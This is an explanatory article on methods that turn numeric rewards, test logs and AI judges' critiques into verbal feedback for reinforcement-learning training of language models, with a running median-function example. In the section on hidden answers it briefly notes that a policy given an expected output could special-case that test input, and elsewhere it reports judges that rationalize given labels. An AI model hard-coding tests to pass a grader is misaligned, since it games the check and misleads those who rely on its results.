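# Turning numeric rewards and automated judgments into verbal feedback for training language models

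## Background: graders, scores and training on words

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes several responses to a prompt, an automated process scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behavior) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually a single number. A growing set of methods turns the result into words, ranging from "Your previous answer was incorrect" to a paragraph of criticism, and trains the model on those words, with or without the number.

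A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore describe the model in training as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *grader* is any automated process that assesses a response, and the single number it assigns is the *scalar reward*.

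### Three graders and one flawed function

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or `None` if the list is empty. The policy writes a function that sorts the list and returns the middle item. This works for lists of odd length. For lists of even length, it returns the upper of the two middle items instead of their average, and it crashes on an empty list. The graders have ten unit tests, small programs that each compare the function's output with the right answer. Two of them use even-length lists and one uses an empty list, so the function passes 7 of 10.

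*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two common ways to turn test results into a reward. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so the median function gets 0. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests that pass, so the median function gets 0.7. The pass rate can be a poor measure of how close a program is to correct, because a brute-force program can pass most tests by a shortcut, while a program that needs one small fix may fail several. Feedback such as "mostly correct" would share some of this vagueness if it were based on the pass rate. Li and colleagues trained three models with each reward, and the pass rate gave no reliable gain by the end of training. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 46.4% of test problems on the first try after all-or-nothing training and 44.2% after pass-rate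 training.

Many tasks have no tests to run. One option for these is a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs a number for any prompt and response. It is typically trained on comparisons between answers to the same question (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeekMath*). The number has no natural units and comes without reasons.

The other option is a *judge*, a language model instructed to assess responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several versions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the simplest, the judge receives the prompt and the response and returns a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. If such a judge gives the median function 6 out of 10, the rescaled score is 0.6 if the code divides by ten, or 0.56 if it maps 1 to 0 and 10 to 1.

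A judge can also work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for the particular prompt. Either it gives one overall score with the rubric in view, or it answers yes or no to each criterion and the code adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Imagine a rubric for the median function:

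- handles odd-length lists (essential, met)
- handles unsorted lists (essential, met)
- averages the middle items of even-length lists (important, not met)
- returns `None` for an empty list (important, not met)
- is easy to read (optional, met)

The reward is 2.3 / 3.7, or about 0.62. That is close to the 6 out of 10, but a person could now look up which two criteria failed. A variant in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists undesirable properties, and a response earns the weight of each one it avoids.

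The quality of the score depends a good deal on the rubric. A policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained on plain 1-to-10 scores reached 23.9% on held-out medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, while one trained on overall scores from a judge given the rubric reached 35.9%.

### One update, with numbers

What does the training algorithm do with a reward? A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the *advantage*, which sets the direction and size of the update:

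advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four attempts at the median function under the all-or-nothing reward. The group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Response | Tests passed | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| B (the flawed function above) | 7 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 10 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

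Implementations differ slightly in the last step, which changes the size of the results but not their signs. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the population standard deviation, as the table does. The sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, would give ±0.87. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) skips the division by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5.

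For each token in a response, the algorithm then computes the change in the weights that would make that token more likely, and multiplies the change by the advantage. (GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and penalizes drift from a reference model.) Every token of a response gets the same advantage. In response B, the call that sorts the list is right and the line that picks the middle item is wrong, but both get −1. Sorting also occurs in A and D, where it gets +1, so the undeserved penalties tend to cancel, but only over many samples.

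On hard problems, all four responses often fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

In GRPO, the same score can also make a response more or less likely, depending on how the other responses in its group score. Under the pass-rate reward, B gets 0.7. If the other three responses score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, B's advantage is about +1.6, but if they score 1, 1 and 0.9, it is about −1.6. A phrase like "mostly correct" sounds the same in both cases.

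### Words in, numbers out, and the reverse

*Verbalization* means turning a grader's result into words and then using those words in training. The words must come from the grading, whether from the score alone, the log of the test run or a judge's remarks. They must also be used to update the policy's weights, either as part of the prompt or as text that the policy learns to produce. For response B, the words could be "Your previous answer was incorrect", "Input [1, 2, 3, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3", or a judge's comment that the function ignores lists of even length.

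A judge may already give feedback in words, so there may be no need to convert a number. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that returns a scalar reward together with notes on what went well, what went wrong and how to improve. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the scalar, so verbalization in this case mostly means keeping the notes as well.

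The reverse is *scalarization*, which reduces a critique to one or more numbers per response. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to critique responses and list the good and poor stretches of text in each, then trained a smaller model to do the same. During reinforcement learning, each token in a good stretch gets +1, each token in a poor stretch gets −1, and the rest get 0. In one of the paper's coding examples, the policy writes a program to check whether two strings of parentheses can be joined into a balanced one, but the program doesn't try both orders. An ordinary reward model gives the program a score of −2. The *Text2Grad* reward model writes out what is missing and marks the faulty loop, and the update lowers the probability of the loop's tokens. After the update, the function passes every test.

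The policy receives only the minus signs, never the explanation. This works well when an error sits in a particular place, but less well for omissions. One sample critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry about rejection. A missing sentence has no tokens to mark, so the annotator marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor stretches. Reasoning in words still improves the results, even though the policy never sees it. Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.1% across four coding benchmarks for their method, 62.5% for training with a scalar reward, and 59.2% for a version whose annotator marked the stretches without first reasoning in words.

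Some verbalizing methods also produce a number for each token, so they can look like methods that don't verbalize. We count a method as verbalization if the words of the feedback appear in the policy's input or output. Hübotter and colleagues meet this test because they put the test output into the policy's prompt, then measure how much each token's probability changes. In *Text2Grad*, only the reward model handles the words, so we don't count it as verbalization.

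In a third use of verbal feedback, which is older and more familiar, a user or a tool points out a mistake and the model revises its answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a remark that step 3 of a calculation should divide by 2, not 4. The remark corrects that calculation but doesn't change the model. Likewise, when a coding agent runs tests, gets an error message and repairs its program, the model stays the same until somebody collects the agent's attempts and trains on them.

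Even when a model is trained with critiques, its first attempts may not improve. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied standard reinforcement learning to two-turn conversations consisting of an attempt, a critique and a second attempt. The second attempts improved, but the first ones hardly did. The policy had become better at using critiques, which is of little help to a user who wants a good answer immediately and has no critique to offer. Much of the design of the training methods is therefore aimed at getting the model to apply what the critique teaches in its first attempt.

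### Why turn a number back into words?

It seems a roundabout thing to do. The grader has a number and the algorithm wants a number.

One argument for verbal feedback is that a model can interpret it using what it has already learned. In GRPO, the reward multiplies a change in the weights and never becomes part of the model's input, so the model's knowledge of medians, Python or error messages plays no part in interpreting it. Text can go into the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues use a simple template containing the question, a line announcing feedback on an unsuccessful earlier attempt, the output of the test run, and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. If that output shows "IndexError: list index out of range" and an empty list as the input, a model trained on many programmers' discussions can probably work out what to change.

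Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the general argument in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. They argue that a pretrained language model already knows a lot about what sentences mean, so it can use a remark like "Good start, but the code can be more efficient" without having it converted to a number. Scalarization seemed unavoidable, they write, because reinforcement learning algorithms needed numbers.

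A numeric reward can be put directly into the prompt, but the evidence on whether models use it is mixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models their own earlier attempts, each with a score after the word "Reward", and asked for another try. The answers improved from round to round with no change to the weights, and results were worse without the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the attempts but flipped the scores so that the best attempt had the lowest reward, replaced them with random values, or removed them. The improvement curve barely changed. In a further test with fixed attempts, covering six models and 360 model-problem pairs, only 14 pairs showed a gain that depended on having the true rewards. Most of the benefit seems to come from including earlier attempts in the prompt.

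The experiment with flipped scores seems more informative, because flipped scores should have badly misled a model that was really using the rewards. A weak response to "Reward: 0.7" suggests that a bare number in a prompt gives a model little information it can use, but it doesn't prove that "mostly correct" would work better.

A training method can use both verbal feedback and numerical rewards. *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets language influence which responses the policy tries and uses numerical rewards to update the weights. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does something similar to train a system that recommends products. A simulated customer comments on each recommendation, the policy makes a second one with the comment in its prompt, and scalar rewards then rank both. Chen, Lin and colleagues use comments this way because an algorithm cannot compute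 a gradient through a written comment, so the comment has to affect training through the responses it leads to.

### Three questions about the median function

If a training script replaces the function's 0.7 with "mostly correct", a function that passes 9 tests may well get the same phrase. A longer message about even-length lists would give information that no number between 0 and 1 can. What is lost when phrases replace scores, and does more detailed wording make up for it?

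A numeric score has a definite effect on the update once the other scores in its group are known. The effect of "mostly correct" depends on what the policy learned about those words from its training text. Nothing ensures that this effect is stronger than that of "partly correct", or that it is closer to the effect of 0.7 than to that of 0.4.

Graders make mistakes. If a judge gives a 6 to an answer that should have received a 9, the update may be too weak or point the wrong way. If the judge explains its 6 by describing a bug that does not exist, the policy has a specific false statement in its prompt and may learn to repair code that was fine. Does an incorrect score or an incorrect explanation do more damage?

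## How a score becomes a sentence

The wording of feedback depends on the information used to write it. A short script may use only the score, or it may also use the log of the test run. A language model can also read the response. The median function from the last section, which passes 7 of 10 tests, gets a very different message in each case.

### Wording from the score alone

To produce *template feedback*, the training code uses only the score to pick one of a few fixed sentences. The idea is older than most of the methods covered here. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) took datasets of human comparisons between two answers to the same question and wrote the result of each comparison into the training text. They put the preferred answer after "Good:" and the other after "Bad:", or put both into a longer template with the phrases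 "A good summary" and "a worse summary". The code chose a template at random for each example. Liu and colleagues noted that people could have written free comments instead.

"Good" here means only that a person preferred this answer to the one it was compared with. A mediocre summary is therefore labeled "good" if the other summary was poor and "worse" if it was excellent.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) labels texts with new symbols, called reward tokens, instead of English words. The code scores a pool of texts written by the model, sorts them by score and cuts the pool into five groups of equal size, each with its own token. During training, the code puts each text's token in front of its prompt. To get a good text later, the user puts the top group's token in front of the prompt. In one experiment the scores came from a toxicity detector, so the top token marked the least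 toxic fifth of the pool.

The model has to learn from examples what a token like this means, whereas it already has some idea of what "mostly correct" means from its earlier training. The token also represents a text's rank rather than its score, so a text in the top group can drop to a middle group as better texts enter the pool, even if its score stays the same.

The simplest template is in Critique-GRPO, a method for mathematics and science problems introduced in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A rule compares the model's final answer with the right one and sets the reward to 1 or 0. If the reward is 0, the code writes "The generated solution is incorrect." The paper calls this an *indicative critique*. Another version adds the right answer, for example that the ground truth is 7/25. The rest of the wording is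 still fixed, but the feedback now includes a fact about the problem that the reward does not contain.

### Wording from the test record

*Execution feedback* is the text that comes out of running code. The messages that Hübotter and colleagues used follow the style of LeetCode, a website where people practice programming problems. One of them has four parts:

- the kind of failure, a runtime error (wrong answers and memory errors have their own formats)
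- the exception, a division by zero
- the place, line 73 of a function called `separateSquares`
- the last input that the program received, `[[26,30,2],[11,23,1]]`

Each part narrows the search for the error in a way that a reward of 0 does not. The exception shows which operation failed, the line number shows where, and the input gives the model a case to trace step by step.

Unlike a pass rate, the message also doesn't show how many tests the program passed. A program that fails one test and a program that fails nine can produce the same text if both crash on the same input. If the run stops at the first failure, as the heading "Last Executed Input" suggests, the message for the median function depends on the order of the tests. It reports a crash if the empty list comes first, but only a wrong answer if an even-length list comes first.

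The policy doesn't always get the error message, either. The prompt template of Hübotter and colleagues also has a slot for a correct solution. If any attempt in the group succeeded, the code puts a successful one in that slot and leaves out the error message. In the group of four from the last section, A and D passed every test, so the feedback on B would be the program from A or D instead of B's own error. Error messages appear only when every attempt at a problem failed, a case in which GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward provides no learning signal. The slot for a correct solution also makes the method usable with graders that return only a number, since a response that scored well can serve as the text.

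### Wording from a reader of the response

A judge can comment on things that no test measures, such as clarity or gaps in an argument. How specific its comments are depends largely on its instructions. Luo and colleagues wrote an unusually restrictive prompt for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and must put all of the following into one reply:

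- a reaction of one to three sentences in the voice of an ordinary user, with no technical terms from the question or answer
- a short analysis of correctness, logical rigor, completeness and clarity
- a summary in the style of a professional reviewer, which describes the answer only with adjectives and adverbs
- an overall score from 0 to 10

A typical user-style reaction begins "I have no idea what you were trying to say". A reviewer-style summary might describe an answer as correct and clear, or its reasoning as incomplete. The judge gives both words and a score in a single reply, so Luo and colleagues could train their method on the words and a GRPO baseline on the score.

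Under the prompt, the summary cannot mention where the answer goes wrong or how to improve it, which is the information that makes an error message useful. "Partially correct, clear, but incomplete" is closer to several templates side by side than to a bug report, although it does separate qualities that one number would merge. Luo and colleagues argue that a small judge is enough because their method needs honest feedback rather than detailed feedback. The restriction probably has a practical benefit too, because their training reuses favorable summaries as instructions for other questions, where a remark about line 3 of one program would make no sense.

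Other judges have more freedom. The one in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* writes a critique for each of several dimensions, such as believability in a simulated conversation, and then a reflection on the whole. In one version of Critique-GRPO, a model goes through a solution step by step and finishes with a line like "Conclusion: incorrect". The reward comes from that last line, so this version turns a sentence into a score.

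In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep the judge's model and rubric but have the model act as a coach, writing general advice for similar tasks instead of corrections to the response at hand. In one example, the policy has written a chapter of a travel guide to Morocco that describes the markets vividly but calls the country, its food and its culture "amazing" in a single sentence. The coach's advice doesn't mention Morocco. It recommends specific descriptors over repeated superlatives, and it also recommends combining smell, sound and texture, which the chapter had already done well.

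The policy never receives a score under this method, so the coach's notes cannot contradict one. Ye and colleagues report that the notes worked better in training than raw critiques. But because the advice is general, a reader couldn't tell from the notes alone how good the chapter was. A recommendation to combine the senses, for example, reads the same whether the chapter combined them well or not at all.

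### The median function in every form

The messages below are invented but follow the formats just described. The judge and the coach are assumed to have noticed the real faults.

| Form | What the writer sees | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Template, all-or-nothing reward | 0 | The generated solution is incorrect. |
| Template, pass rate | 0.7 | Your function is mostly correct. |
| Execution feedback, even-length list | test log | Wrong Answer. Input: [1, 2, 3, 4]. Output: 3. Expected: 2.5. |
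| Execution feedback, empty list | test log | Runtime Error. IndexError: list index out of range. Line 3 in median. Last Executed Input: []. |
| Judge, user style | the function | It looks neat, but I'm not convinced it always works. |
| Judge, adjectives and adverbs only | the function | Partially correct and clear, but incomplete. |
| Judge, free critique | the function | Sorting first is right. With an even number of items, you return the upper middle one instead of the average, and an empty list crashes the function. |
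| Coach | the function and a rubric | Before finishing, try the code on the smallest and oddest inputs that the task allows. |

Another function might also pass 7 of 10 tests, but fail the other three because it never sorts the list. Both functions would get "mostly correct", which anyone could have written from the score alone. The template is a function of the score, *t* = *g*(*s*), so a person who already knows *s* learns nothing more about the response from *t*. If several scores share a phrase, a person who sees only the phrase can't tell which of those scores the response received.

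Unlike template sentences, execution feedback and critiques can distinguish two responses with equal scores. For example, a test log would show that one function failed on an unsorted list and the other on an even-length list. If a method that uses template sentences beats one that uses numbers, the gain must come from how the policy interprets and uses the words, because they add no facts about the response. With execution feedback or a critique, the gain may come from the added facts.

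A message can belong partly to each kind. "Incorrect, the ground truth is 7/25" restates the score and adds a fact about the problem, but it doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

### When the text and the score disagree

Feedback generated from a template always matches its score unless there is a bug, but a judge produces the text and the number as separate parts of its reply, so the two may not match.

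In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in medical and scientific question answering. Their judges checked responses against one rubric criterion at a time and gave a verdict with a critique. The researchers then used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether the critique supported the verdict. They compared eight settings, which combined two policies, two judges and two subject areas.

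Critiques supported true-or-false verdicts more often than 0-to-10 ratings in seven of the eight settings. This seems natural, because the same critique can fit several ratings. If a criterion asks for three warnings and the response gives two, a critique that points this out clearly supports "false" but could fit a 5 or a 7. The auditing model had instructions to tolerate small differences like this, though, so the mismatches it found should be larger.

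Anyone training on both text and scores faces a trade-off, because ratings make the score more useful than true-or-false verdicts do but make the text less likely to agree with it. Ratings produce fewer ties between responses, and Zhang, Li and colleagues found that they led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons of training on the score. Assessing all criteria in one call saves money, but when the smaller judge, a model with 3 billion parameters, did this, its critiques supported its verdicts much less often. The changes were mixed for the judge with 20 billion parameters.

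When a judge's score and critique disagree, either one may be wrong. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares the scores of AI judges with those of experts on mathematics solutions. In two of its worked cases, the critique is more accurate than the score, because the judge names the student's key error but still gives too high a score. The paper attributes this failure more to how judges apply the marking standard than to how well they detect errors.

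### Critiques that justify a verdict

Luo and colleagues prompt the judge to give its score last, so it can use its own analysis when it picks a number. The judge can also give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried both orders. In seven of eight settings, critiques supported the verdict more often when they came after it.

High agreement does not show that judges should always give the verdict first. A model that explains a verdict it has already given can write whatever fits, so we would expect high agreement from a good rationalizer as well as from a good judge.

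Verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of the eight settings, compared with critique-first judges and judges that wrote no critique. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a mistaken verdict. That is a reason to trust the verdict more when it comes first, but not to trust the critique more. The auditing model checked whether the text supported the verdict, and a false statement can still support a verdict.

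In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested directly for rationalization. Their judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older system that extracts text from the source. The summaries stayed the same, but judges saw them with no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In cases where swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed and whether its language leaned toward the false label. They found substantial rationalization of this kind across the experiments.

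A finished score could easily act like one of those labels. Suppose a training script gives a judge the median function and a score of 0.7, then asks it to explain the score. The judge has to account for the missing 0.3. It may find the two real faults, but it would be under the same pressure to find faults if the function were fine and three tests were broken.

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is to collect the evidence before the judge forms a preference. The judge writes short notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. It then scores the summaries using only these notes, which it can no longer edit. This made both verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels.

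### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

A judge can reach the right verdict and still write a wrong critique. The clearest measurements of this come from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026), which studies *generative reward models*, judges that write a critique of two responses and then choose the better one. The usual training method rewards the choice and ignores the critique. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly by luck or for a bad reason, and training then reinforces the bad reason too.

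The test used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences. A rule checked each model's choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the main points of the model's critique with those of the human one. Among correct choices, these shares came with a flawed critique:

| Judge | Flawed critiques among correct choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.62% |
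| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 44.24% |

In one of the paper's examples, a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution and correctly prefers A. Its critique praises A's structure but calls both answers factually correct, while the human critique points out that B contains historical errors. A policy that received the model's critique as feedback on B might learn to organize its answers better, but it would also learn to treat B's errors as fact.

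On the math benchmark MATH-500, by contrast, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, presumably because it is hard to reach the right number by accident. Judges also rarely gave sound critiques when they chose wrongly, so a training pipeline that knows the right choice can discard many bad critiques by discarding those that come with wrong choices. With these judges, though, between a quarter and almost half of the remaining critiques would still be flawed.

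These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a critique counts as flawed if its main points don't match the human's, even if the judge made a good point that the human left out. On 49 examples that the researchers labeled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison was right 92% of the time, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Without the human critique, Gemini's accuracy fell to 73%, and GPT-5-mini's was only 49%, so handing the critiques to a second judge isn't enough.

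The experiment involved choices between two responses, while most verbal feedback is about one. But a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" also has only two outcomes, so the same kind of luck should be possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues classed 60% of the step-by-step critiques they analyzed as valid, compared with 100% of the one-line messages from a rule.

One response to the problem is to grade the critiques themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewards similarity to human critiques, and trains another model to predict that reward where no human critique exists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, go a step further and check individual points. One model lists the points that a good critique should cover, and another marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with those labels, the critique's quality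 is

quality = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Suppose the list for the median function has three points: it handles odd-length lists, it fails on even-length lists, and it crashes on an empty list. A critique that correctly describes the first two but omits the crash gets 4/5, or 0.8. If it also claims that the function handles an empty list correctly, it gets 4/6, or about 0.67. A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does, which seems right for text that a policy may learn from.

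### Hidden answers in the message

Graders often have information that the policy should not see, such as a reference answer, the hidden tests or the rubric, and text feedback can reveal some of it. The message "Expected: 2.5" reveals the result of one test. This is a useful hint about even-length lists, but a policy could also use it to write a special case for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. If a mathematics problem has a single answer, feedback that includes the expected result reveals everything that an answer checker looks at.

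One version of Critique-GRPO deliberately includes the ground-truth answer in its feedback. In an analysis of problems that a trained model had kept failing, about 2% of the model's revisions were valid whether or not the feedback included the answer.

To keep the reference answer out of the feedback, Luo and colleagues tell the judge to use it only to check correctness and not to mention it. The summary is also made of adjectives and adverbs, which leaves little room for a number. The protection still depends on the judge following its instructions.

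Zhang, Li and colleagues built a stronger barrier between the rubric and the policy for experiments in which the policy revises its answer without further training. The judge first reads the rubric and picks one to three codes from a fixed list of eight kinds of improvement. In a separate call, it writes feedback from the question, the response and those codes, without seeing the rubric. Only the codes pass from the first call to the second, so details of the rubric can't reach the policy this way.

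Whether feedback leaks the answer also depends on how many answers are possible. *EnGRICH* asks a judge that chose the wrong response to try again, and gives it a list of the points its critique missed or got wrong. The prompt reveals neither the right choice nor that the earlier choice was wrong, because with only two options the judge could then just switch to the other one. Similarly, telling a model "Your previous answer was incorrect" gives away the answer to any yes-or-no question.

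## How a model learns from worded feedback

Suppose a judge comments that a model's median function returns the wrong value for lists of even length. Researchers have tried four ways to make the model apply such a comment on its first attempt. They can train the model to write responses that fit a given comment, then ask it for responses that fit praise. They can have it revise its answer, then train it to write the revision straight away. They can measure how the comment changes the probability of each token in the original answer, then adjust the model's probabilities for those tokens accordingly. Or they can train the model to write the comment.

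In the formulas below, *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response and *c* is the feedback. The policy π assigns a response the probability π(*y* | *x*) given only the prompt, and π(*y* | *x*, *c*) given both the prompt and the feedback. Logarithms are natural.

### Conditioning on feedback

A *feedback-conditional policy* is a model that produces the response that would have earned a given piece of feedback. If its prompt contains "Correct and clear" and the request for a median function, it should write a function that a judge would call correct and clear. If the prompt contains "Incoherent and incomplete", it should write a bad one. Luo and colleagues define the ideal version as

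π(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, the model before this training, and *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the judge writes *c* about response *y*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible responses gives the actual probabilities. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior.

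Imagine that the reference policy writes only three versions of the median function:

| Version | Share before | Judge writes "Correct and clear" | Product | Share given the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the upper middle item | 60% | 5% of the time | 0.030 | 11% |
| Averages the two middle items | 30% | 80% of the time | 0.240 | 87% |
| Never sorts the list | 10% | 5% of the time | 0.005 | 2% |

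With the phrase in the prompt, the correct version's share rises from 30% to 87%. The faulty versions keep a small share because the judge sometimes praises them.

Nobody can sample from this ideal policy directly, because the judge comments on finished responses and the model writes one token at a time. Luo and colleagues therefore train a model to approximate it. The reference policy writes responses, the judge comments on each one, and the code puts the comment in front of the prompt, between two special markers. Training then maximizes the average of

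log π(*y* | *x*, *c*)

over all the collected examples. This is ordinary supervised learning, also known as maximum likelihood: the model learns to predict each response from its prompt and its feedback. It works because the pairs of responses and comments occur in the data exactly as often as the reference policy and the judge produce them, so the best possible predictor of *y* from *x* and *c* is the ideal policy above.

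Bad responses stay in the training data and count as much as good ones. The model learns to write them, but only when the prompt contains the sort of feedback they received.

Luo and colleagues also relate this to reinforcement learning. For a piece of positive feedback *c*, the ideal policy maximizes the reward log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*), minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀. The reward is the log-probability that the response receives that exact feedback. An algorithm can't easily maximize this reward directly, since a judge or a human supplies sentences rather than their probabilities, but maximum likelihood needs only the sentences. If the judge writes "correct" about every right answer and never about a wrong one, the ideal policy is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed.

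The formula can only reweight responses that the reference policy already writes occasionally. Luo and colleagues hope the model can go further. If the data contains many programs described as "correct but slow" and many described as "fast but wrong", the model might combine what it has learned about those words to write a program that is both correct and fast. They compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing after being trained on captions about bananas and captions about surfers. This is a reasonable hope for a pretrained model, but the mathematics covers only feedback that appears in the training data.

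A second stage, *online bootstrapping*, improves the model by asking it for praise:

1. The code draws a positive phrase, say "Correct and clear", and puts it in the prompt.
2. The model writes a response.
3. The judge writes fresh feedback on that response.
4. The update makes the response more likely given the fresh feedback.

The choice of feedback in step 4 determines what the model learns each phrase to mean. Suppose the model is given "Correct and clear" in step 1 but writes a function that crashes. The judge might write "Clear but incorrect", and the update then ties the crashing function to that phrase. If step 4 reused the phrase from step 1, the model would learn that "Correct and clear" describes crashing functions. Each round should start from a better mix of responses than the last, because the model is prompted with praise when it writes them.

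The loop can also amplify side effects. When the pool of positive phrases included praise for brevity, responses got shorter, the judge praised them for it, and they got shorter still. The training loss also became unstable. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing phrases about length from the pool.

The researchers use scores to prepare the data, but not to weight the updates. The judge's scores determine which phrases go into the positive pool. In the offline stage, the reference policy writes eight responses per prompt, and the researchers keep a prompt only if it has both right and wrong responses. They then send one right and one wrong response to the judge.

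### Imitating the revised attempt

Models often fix a bad answer after reading a critique of it. *Self-distillation* uses this ability by training the model to imitate, without feedback in its prompt, how it responds with feedback. RLTF-SD, a method from Song and colleagues, applies this to complete revisions.

1. The policy writes a first attempt *y* from the prompt *x*.
2. A judge writes a critique *c*.
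3. The policy writes a revision *y*′ from a prompt that contains *x*, *y* and *c*.
4. A grader gives both attempts a scalar reward, *R*(*y*) and *R*(*y*′).
5. The update changes π(*y*′ | *x*), the probability of writing the revision straight away from the original prompt.

Standard reinforcement learning on the same conversation would change π(*y*′ | *x*, *y*, *c*) in step 5, which mostly makes the model better at using critiques. RLTF-SD leaves the attempt and the critique out of the prompt, so it trains the model's first answer to a user.

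For each revision, the update is

(*R*(*y*′) − *b*) · ∇ log π(*y*′ | *x*)

The first factor is the advantage, where *b* is the *baseline*, the reward that the revision has to exceed. The second factor is the change in the weights that would make the revision more likely as a first attempt.

In GRPO, the baseline is the average reward of the group, so the obvious choice for *b* is the average reward of the revisions. But suppose the critiques are so good that every revision is correct. Every reward then equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from a set of perfect examples. If each of *N* revisions succeeds with probability *p*, all the rewards are equal with probability

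*p*ᴺ + (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of eight revisions has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is about 66%. The update vanishes more often as the critiques become more useful.

Song and colleagues instead set *b* to the average reward of the *first attempts*. The advantage then measures how much better a revision is than what the model usually writes without help. The table compares the two baselines for a group of four, assuming that every attempt gets a revision:

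| First attempts correct | Revisions correct | Advantage of a correct revision, baseline from revisions | Advantage of a correct revision, baseline from first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline comes from first attempts, correct revisions stop affecting training only once the model no longer needs them. The top row shows the case in which ordinary GRPO learns nothing. Subtracting *R*(*y*), the reward of the attempt that the revision replaced, would also avoid the problem, but Song and colleagues expect it to make the updates noisier.

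There is a statistical objection to step 5. The policy wrote the revision with the critique in view, and the update treats it as if the policy had written it without. The textbook correction is an *importance weight*, which multiplies each update by

π(*y*′ | *x*) / π(*y*′ | *x*, *y*, *c*)

On average, this correction gives exactly the right gradient for the reward of first attempts, but the ratio is a product over all the tokens. If each token of a 200-token revision is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Most revisions then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and a few with large weights dominate it. Song and colleagues tried the correction, including versions that cap the ratio, and found training less stable than without it.

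So RLTF-SD leaves out the importance weight and accepts some bias. This seems a good trade, because the weight would most reduce the influence of revisions the model would hardly ever have written unaided, and the model probably learns the most from those.

A simpler method, *rejection sampling*, imitates the correct revisions and ignores the rest. It is the special case in which *b* is zero and the reward is 1 or 0. RLTF-SD, by contrast, makes incorrect revisions less likely whenever some of the first attempts succeeded. The full algorithm adds ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns, in which a first attempt is credited with its own reward plus a discounted share of the revision's reward.

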